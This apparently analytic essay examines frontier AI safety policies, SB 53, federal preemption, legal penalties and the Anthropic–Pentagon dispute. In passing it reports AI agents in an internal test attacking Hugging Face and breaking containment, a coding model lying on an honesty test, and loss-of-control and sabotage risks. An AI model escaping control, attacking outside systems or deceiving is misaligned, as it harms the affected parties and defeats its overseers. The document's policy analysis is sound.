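Disobeying a court order is legally riskier than disobeying a statute. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against civil rights marchers who had disobeyed an injunction without first asking a court to lift it. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, it overturned a conviction under the city's parade ordinance for one of the same marches, because the city had applied the ordinance unconstitutionally. A company accused of breaking a statute can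 argue in its defence that the statute is invalid, but a company that ignores a court order generally can't defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid.

Withdrawal also has to come early. The email provider Lavabit closed in August 2013 after the US government demanded its encryption keys, but by then a court had held it in contempt for not handing them over. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014.

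John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law by people willing to accept the legal consequences. A company that refuses to obey a law should meet at least those conditions, and should also show that it does not profit from refusing. Its directors would still be subject to Delaware's rule against knowingly breaking the law, so shutting down the product or resigning will nearly always be the better course for them.

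### Two hypothetical orders

In the first example, Congress holds hearings and passes a law requiring developers to deliver each new frontier model's weights to a federal testing laboratory 30 days before release. The published law explains its purpose and provides for appeals. One company's policy forbids moving weights off its own servers, because anyone who stole them could remove the model's safeguards.

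The law passes on all five questions, so the company should plan to comply. It can deliver the weights in encrypted form, on hardware that logs every access, and ask the laboratory to keep them off any network. It can also apply for an exemption that would let government staff test the model on the company's premises. If the laboratory refuses, the company should deliver the weights, record its objection and amend its policy to permit the transfer.

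Evidence that the laboratory could not protect the weights would change the analysis, because theft is irreversible. The company could then ask a court to suspend delivery until the laboratory fixed the problem. If the court refused, the company could still obey the law by not releasing the model, because the duty to deliver would then never arise.

In the second example, an agency official emails a company on a Friday, ordering it to switch off its bioweapon filters for an unnamed group of users by Monday and to tell nobody. The official cites no statute, gives no reasons and mentions no way to appeal.

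The company should immediately ask for the legal basis of the order, preserve the email, and keep the filters on while it waits for an answer. Extra safeguards cannot replace the filters if the company does not know who the users are, and complying under protest would be unsafe because the harm could be irreversible. Its lawyers should prepare an emergency court application before Monday. If the official never identifies any legal authority for the order, refusing it breaks no law.

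If the official returns on Monday with a court order, the company can no longer rely on its own view that the demand is invalid. It should immediately appeal and ask for a stay. If both fail, it will have to check whether the order allows it to stop serving the users altogether. The company will have to choose between obeying and openly refusing only if the order also forbids ending service.

### When companies draft the rules

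The democratic argument for obeying the law depends on the public's representatives deciding what the law requires. Companies have information that legislators need, but they also benefit from weak enforcement and from rules that rivals struggle to meet. Khan argues that lawmakers would not satisfy the democratic principle OpenAI endorses if they merely ratified companies' proposals, and that they need their own capacity to develop policy.

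OpenAI's federal proposal, published on 2 June 2026, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release once CAISI had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up. OpenAI responds that a new institution should take on powers gradually, and that developers would have to publish the findings and how they responded to them.

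Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published later that month, proposed stronger powers. An agency could seek fines, stop a developer from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the framework suggests limiting the agency to listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and requiring it to go to court. In an emergency the agency might act before going to court, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it.

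The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was narrower. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet SB 53's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and the companies they assessed could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

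Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's version could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could issue an emergency order first. The developer could then demand a rapid hearing where the government would have to justify the order, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. Both bills would block some other federal ways to halt a model, so the main difference is whether the model stays in use while the developer and the government argue.

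| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI could not; the developer decides | Displaces state laws on the same frontier risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June | An agency, through a court or subject to review | Displaces them only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and then narrowly |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Federal officials, by emergency order | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
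| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Displaces state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied for the company, and thezvi quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated some of the framework's ideas and was not everything Anthropic wanted. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse but accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He added that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds borrowed from California.

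thezvi objects that with those thresholds the attack on Hugging Face would have triggered nothing. That is a good objection to the blocking power, since the attack caused limited damage. It is less convincing on reporting, because Cimino says that the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. He also says that a court could halt a model's use inside the company, a power that thezvi calls a big improvement.

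Bullock suggested a reason other than self-interest for the draft's weaker shutdown power. In comments that appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Pentagon. But the draft left out a compromise that Anthropic's own framework had already described, the temporary emergency order that lapses without a court's approval.

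Amodei responded separately to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had cited the draft as one of several reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. In the reply, which thezvi reprints, Amodei argued that Anthropic had repeatedly accepted commercial costs for safety and had pushed for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. According to thezvi, Amodei also conceded that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

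If Congress enacted a company's draft after open debate, the law would still be legitimate. Anyone assessing it should compare the draft with the final text and find out who else had a chance to change it. A company that helped write a lenient law has less excuse for treating that law as the limit of its responsibilities.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. It could free a frontier developer from a state duty that conflicts with the company's policy, or from its legal obligation under SB 53 to keep a promise it made.

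Technology companies want a single national standard. OpenAI favours what it calls reverse federalism, in which states develop similar laws and Congress then replaces them with a national version. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) defends this approach on OpenAI's behalf and presents the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned at a debate on 1 December that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. That would be a real conflict, but his example concerns online safety, not frontier models.

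The industry's economic case is less certain. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

Opponents fear that Congress would remove working protections and put little in their place. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, an earlier House draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Khan worries that if preemption took effect before CAISI had working standards, there would be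 neither state rules nor a functioning federal system. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was ready.

Anthropic's position has been inconsistent. Its June framework opposed preemption unless federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed, but its draft bill would override state rules without including all of those measures. Cimino has since promised to rewrite the preemption language so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

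On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected the public more than the federal one. Developers would then follow whichever law was stricter, much as they do now with state laws and their own policies. Courts or regulators would still have to decide which law is more protective when one has a shorter deadline and the other has a broader definition of an incident.

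The revised bill's prospects are unclear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January. The original bill went to two House committees in July, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends. At the start of December, Trahan had not released the full revised text, and California's SB 53 remained in force.

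## Writing a safety policy that the law will enforce

When a law makes a company's published promises enforceable, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer intends to have outside experts test every new model, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance it will skip a test under pressure to release. In a voluntary policy, it can promise the tests and explain itself if it misses one. But SB 53 obliges it to follow its framework, so a missed test would break the law, and its lawyers will prefer "we may consult outside experts". The company might run the same tests under either wording, but under the weaker one, nobody has grounds to object if it stops.

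SB 53 is open to this problem because it leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. California's legislature had earlier passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a working group on frontier models, according to a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A statute that set minimum commitments would reduce the incentive, since no company could promise less than the minimum. The EU Code partly does this by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

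### One document or two

A company can put all its commitments in one document, or publish a compliance framework alongside a more ambitious voluntary policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a single document is workable. It is written for an imaginary developer and combines the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53, marking which of the two each passage comes from. It also includes a section on reports about internal use. METR says it does not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

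If a company uses one document as both its voluntary policy and the one the law requires, staff know which rules to follow, and a regulator can enforce every firm promise. But the company will word every promise with penalties in mind, and it must publicly justify each material change, even a change to an experimental commitment. A company may also want its voluntary policy to focus on dangers that the law does not single out, as Anthropic's does with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

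| | One document | Two documents |
|---|---|---|
| What SB 53 makes enforceable | Every firm promise | Promises in the compliance framework, or that it adopts |
| Effect on ambition | Pressure to soften everything | Room for ambitious promises, which the company can more easily drop |
| Changing a promise | Publish and justify each material change | The same, but only for the compliance framework |
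| Likely misunderstanding | Readers take a vague aim for a promise | Readers take a voluntary promise for a legal duty |

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose to have two documents. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher criticises Anthropic's choice on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. She says Anthropic has a detailed voluntary policy that nobody can enforce and a binding one that is vague and discretionary. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the binding policy, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

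The criticism is more about what Anthropic put in each document than about its decision to have two. A company can keep its research goals in a voluntary policy and still be bound by its most important promises, such as the conditions for releasing a model or using it widely inside the company. It can do this by adopting named sections of the voluntary policy in its compliance framework. The framework should cite a specific version and date, so that a later edit to the voluntary policy does not change the legal duty unnoticed.

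### What the compliance frameworks leave out

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In Anthropic's summary, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also describes the company's capability tiers, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents. By July 2026 the framework also covered harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026).

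The framework therefore covers more kinds of risk than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Gallagher objects that the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

A further claim, that the framework contains nothing binding on internal use, is harder to assess because Anthropic's summaries neither confirm nor refute it. They list sabotage and loss of control, which can arise inside the company, but mention no specific limit on internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so a framework that omitted this would violate the law. But a company can describe how it manages a risk without promising to stop anything. To check the claim, a reader would need to look in the framework for a sentence that states what Anthropic will not do internally until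 it has met some condition.

Anthropic's voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. California cannot penalise Anthropic under SB 53 simply for missing this deadline unless the compliance framework repeats it.

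OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows a similar pattern.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Release | No release at "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No deployment while remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
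| Before release | Safeguards during development at "Critical" | Covers internal use "in some cases" |
| Outside experts | Safety Advisory Group may seek outside views | OpenAI "may solicit" outside views |

The compliance framework's clearest commitment is that OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. But the framework's tiers describe what a model can do and don't list the safeguards that each tier requires, and OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. A regulator could act if OpenAI released a model that it had judged too risky, or failed to document why it thought the risk acceptable, but would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI's judgment was wrong.

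The phrase "in some cases" is a larger gap. OpenAI applies its risk process to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. It does not specify which cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test, so this wording leaves room to argue over whether the process would cover a similar test today.

### Which document governs

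OpenAI's compliance framework has no clause stating whether it or the Preparedness Framework prevails if the two differ. It describes them as "together" setting out the company's practices, and allows them to define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI announced the compliance framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation", which explains where the ideas came from but does not settle a contradiction. Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" its own coverage to separate documents. If the policy and one of those documents covered the same decision, an employee would still not know which to follow.

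SB 53 supplies half of the answer by requiring the company to follow its compliance framework when that is stricter. A company could supply the other half with a short clause:

> If this framework and our voluntary safety policy differ, we will follow whichever gives more protection. If the law prevents this, or we depart from the voluntary policy for another reason, we will publish an explanation within 30 days.

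If the company put the clause in its compliance framework, departing from the voluntary policy without explanation would violate SB 53. Company lawyers may resist the clause for that reason, but the company could still change course if it explained why.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Some policies allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

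The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can get the same help from another company. But the conditions would still let a company weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90. The first company could drop to 92 and remain more protective than its rival, but it would let through eight dangerous requests in every 100 instead of one. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors, as several companies do, could lower standards across the industry over time.

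OpenAI's compliance framework does not repeat the clause. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under its voluntary policy, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the binding framework. But it could argue that the rival's model affects how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's clauses about competitors mainly commit it to do more when rivals are careful. Besides its conditional promises to delay, it promises that if a rival has a significantly better safeguard that costs no more to adopt, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

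Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers create. If it relies on that argument and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make Anthropic's reasoning visible but do not set a level of risk at which it must stop.

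A competitor clause would be easier to enforce if it required the company to name the rival model, publish its evidence, and restore the safeguard after a fixed period unless it renewed the finding. The clause should also set minimum safeguards that apply whatever competitors do.

### Why Anthropic removed its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge.

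Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone may let less careful companies set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

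Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher quotes him as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors did not. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

Anthropic was close to one threshold when it rewrote its policy. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had mitigated them. The timing fits Karnofsky's concern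 about biased measurement, but it also fits the suspicion that Anthropic loosened its policy just as the policy was about to become burdensome.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. Whether the change does more good than harm, in GovAI's view, depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

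Anthropic's collective-action argument is a reasonable case against an unconditional promise to stop, but it does not justify leaving the replacement commitments unenforceable. The new policy requires risk reports that discuss whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds and whether it meets the safety standards it recommends for the industry. Anthropic could put the promise to disclose these facts in its compliance framework without losing much competitive advantage, because disclosing them does not let a competitor take the lead.

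### How much the policies promised before the law applied

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. They gave each company a score on each criterion, 780 in all, and supported every score with quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic ranked first and Cohere last.

They also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median overall score, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had published on each criterion.

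| Area | Median score | Score using the best published practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established methods from other industries. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best published practices score 28%, which suggests some of the methods do not yet exist. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

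The study measures whether a document contains a commitment, so it cannot show whether a company is safer in practice than its document suggests. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Their criteria come from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write, and a company that disagreed with that framework could dispute its marks. But anyone can check the companies' documents for the discretionary wording the researchers found.

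### Whether the law caused the weakening

The timing gives little support to the idea that SB 53 caused companies to weaken their voluntary policies. Anthropic was already loosening its policy in October 2024, before SB 53 passed. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced some specific testing methods with general requirements. It also disclosed that it had finished one earlier round of tests three days late.

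OpenAI's policy also changed before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In February, OpenAI (2025) still stated that only models with a risk score of "high" or below after safeguards could "continue to be developed". The April version requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, which leaves more room for judgement about when development may continue. In May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

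Anthropic removed its pause pledge after the law took effect, but the reasons it gave were about competitors and measurement. It had already moved its SB 53 commitments into a separate document, so fear of a California penalty is a weak explanation for changing its voluntary policy. That explanation is still possible, because companies do not publish the legal advice they receive.

The law probably had more influence on the compliance frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote them to satisfy legal requirements, and they cover risks that the companies' voluntary policies omit. OpenAI's framework is also weaker on unreleased models than its voluntary policy is. That would be expected if OpenAI were avoiding enforceable promises, but nobody knows what it would have promised in a single document.

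When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 ensured companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly later". Two months afterwards it openly dropped the pause pledge, and SB 53 did not prevent this. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. A stricter law could require notice before such a change takes effect, so that a company could not relax a rule on the day it wanted to break it.

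Voluntary policies can also influence later laws. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post explaining Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, describes an early hope that legislators would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation. American states largely followed existing practice. If they do so again, a weaker voluntary policy could lead to a weaker statute.

### One commitment in three forms

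Wording determines how much a regulator can enforce. Suppose a company wants to promise safeguards before its staff make wide use of a new model. It could write any of these:

1. "We aim to have appropriate safeguards in place before our staff make extensive use of a new model."
2. "Before extensive internal use of a new model, our safety committee will assess its risks and may require further safeguards."
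3. "We will not give more than 50 people access to a new model until our head of security has signed a record confirming two things: that we log all the model's actions, and that testers from another team have spent ten working days trying to evade our monitoring. The chief executive may waive this rule once per model, in writing, for up to 14 days. We will publish each waiver within 30 days."

Now suppose the company gives 400 engineers access on 3 March, and the testers do not finish until 20 March.

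| Wording | What a regulator could prove | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Very little, unless the company made no effort at all | What counts as "appropriate" and "extensive" |
| Process | Whether the committee assessed the model before 3 March | Whether its decision was reasonable |
| Specific rule | That 400 people had access without a signed record | Whether a valid waiver applied |

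Under the third wording, the company has broken its promise even if the chief executive signed a waiver on 3 March, because the waiver would have expired on 17 March. The regulator can establish this from access logs and two signed documents, without deciding how dangerous the model was.

Specific rules have drawbacks. Ten days of testing may be too little for a more capable model, and a company could comply with a number but ignore its purpose, for example by giving 50 people access and letting them run tasks for everyone else. In 2024, Anthropic found that it could not confidently make predictions about a safety margin it had specified a year earlier. A company can reduce these problems by putting technical figures in an annex that it reviews every few months and stating in the main text that it must meet them.

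METR's example framework contains a specific rule for cyberattacks. A model reaches one tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber capabilities. A regulator can check the test result and the dates of these steps.

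A precise threshold does not help if the policy leaves unclear which models it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the threshold did not apply because it had built the model for coding. xAI could not have used that defence if the rule had said "any model, whatever its intended use".

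In Google's case, the dispute was over what triggers a new assessment. Its framework calls for one when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that evaluations of the earlier model applied, and later that additional evaluations had confirmed that the new version was safe to launch. A numerical trigger, such as any ten-point gain on a listed test, would have made it clearer whether the update called for a new assessment.

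### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI also depends on the scope of a promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered a duty under the Preparedness Framework to add safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". Gallagher recounts that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

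OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Two critics of the company, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

| Reading | Condition for misalignment safeguards | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex |
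|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cyber capability | OpenAI had to apply them |
| OpenAI | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | OpenAI had to apply them only if the model had that autonomy |

OpenAI's reading does not fully settle whether it needed the safeguards, because the company accepted that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. According to its later compliance framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

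A court would also have to decide how to read an ambiguous promise. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they tend to read unclear penal laws in favour of the accused, which would favour OpenAI. A safety framework resembles a contract because the company writes it, and a penal law because a statute enforces it with penalties.

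Gallagher reports no official action over the release and points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model ships. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the attack on Hugging Face. No one appears to have ruled on which reading of the framework is right.

OpenAI published its separate compliance framework in May, about three months after the release. That framework does not tie misalignment safeguards to a particular cyber tier. If OpenAI released a similar model today, a regulator relying on the framework would have a harder case to make than the Midas Project did, because it would have to argue that the safeguards were not "appropriate" or that the remaining risk was not "acceptable".

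### What a breach can cost

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company runs a model for 90 days without a promised safeguard, a court might find one violation or 90, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $90 million. A framework could reduce this uncertainty by stating whether a duty applies once per model or continuously.

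The Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the exception could protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied if OpenAI reasonably believed the narrower reading. The missing safeguards could still be a violation if the framework was binding and a court adopted the broader reading.

Consumer-deception law can apply to promises that a company leaves out of its compliance framework. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the commission has long used it against companies that break their published privacy policies. A first case usually ends in an order to change the practice. Violating that order can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier order.

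California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A company that falsely told enough customers that outside experts had tested its model could therefore owe far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

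A company that announces a change to its policy before acting on it has usually deceived nobody, and so has not broken these laws, unless it never intended to keep the original promise. These laws also apply only to commercial statements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, which false-advertising law could cover. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about a safety policy that a company cites to win customers. The policy may also be evidence in other lawsuits.

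The EU's penalties are larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. The Act, not the Code of Practice, authorizes the fine, but a signatory that ignores its own framework loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

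For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum penalties compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum | Share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% |

The European maximum is 600 times the Californian maximum of $1 million. The company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes, and about $385 million in a week. If following its framework delayed a release by a week and cost it 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million, which is more than a single Californian penalty. A European fine near the maximum would cost more than the entire week's revenue.

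## When a government demands what the policy forbids

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its AI models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors. The limits came from Anthropic's usage policy, not its frontier safety policy, but the dispute is a well-documented example of a government demanding what a company's own rules forbid. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute, with opposite results.

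### How the dispute developed

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

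At first the department did not object to the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while negotiating to put Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

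Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the two threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

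Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. Lin's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case in Washington, describe what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth orders the designation and bars military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic |
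| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two statutes |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures challenged in California |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
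| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat. He also complained that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

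### Why the courts reached different results

The two designations rested on different statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) instead concerns the risk of similar acts by "any person."

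Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the department had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try this, and that the department tested each new version and decided whether to install it.

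She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none was available. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael.

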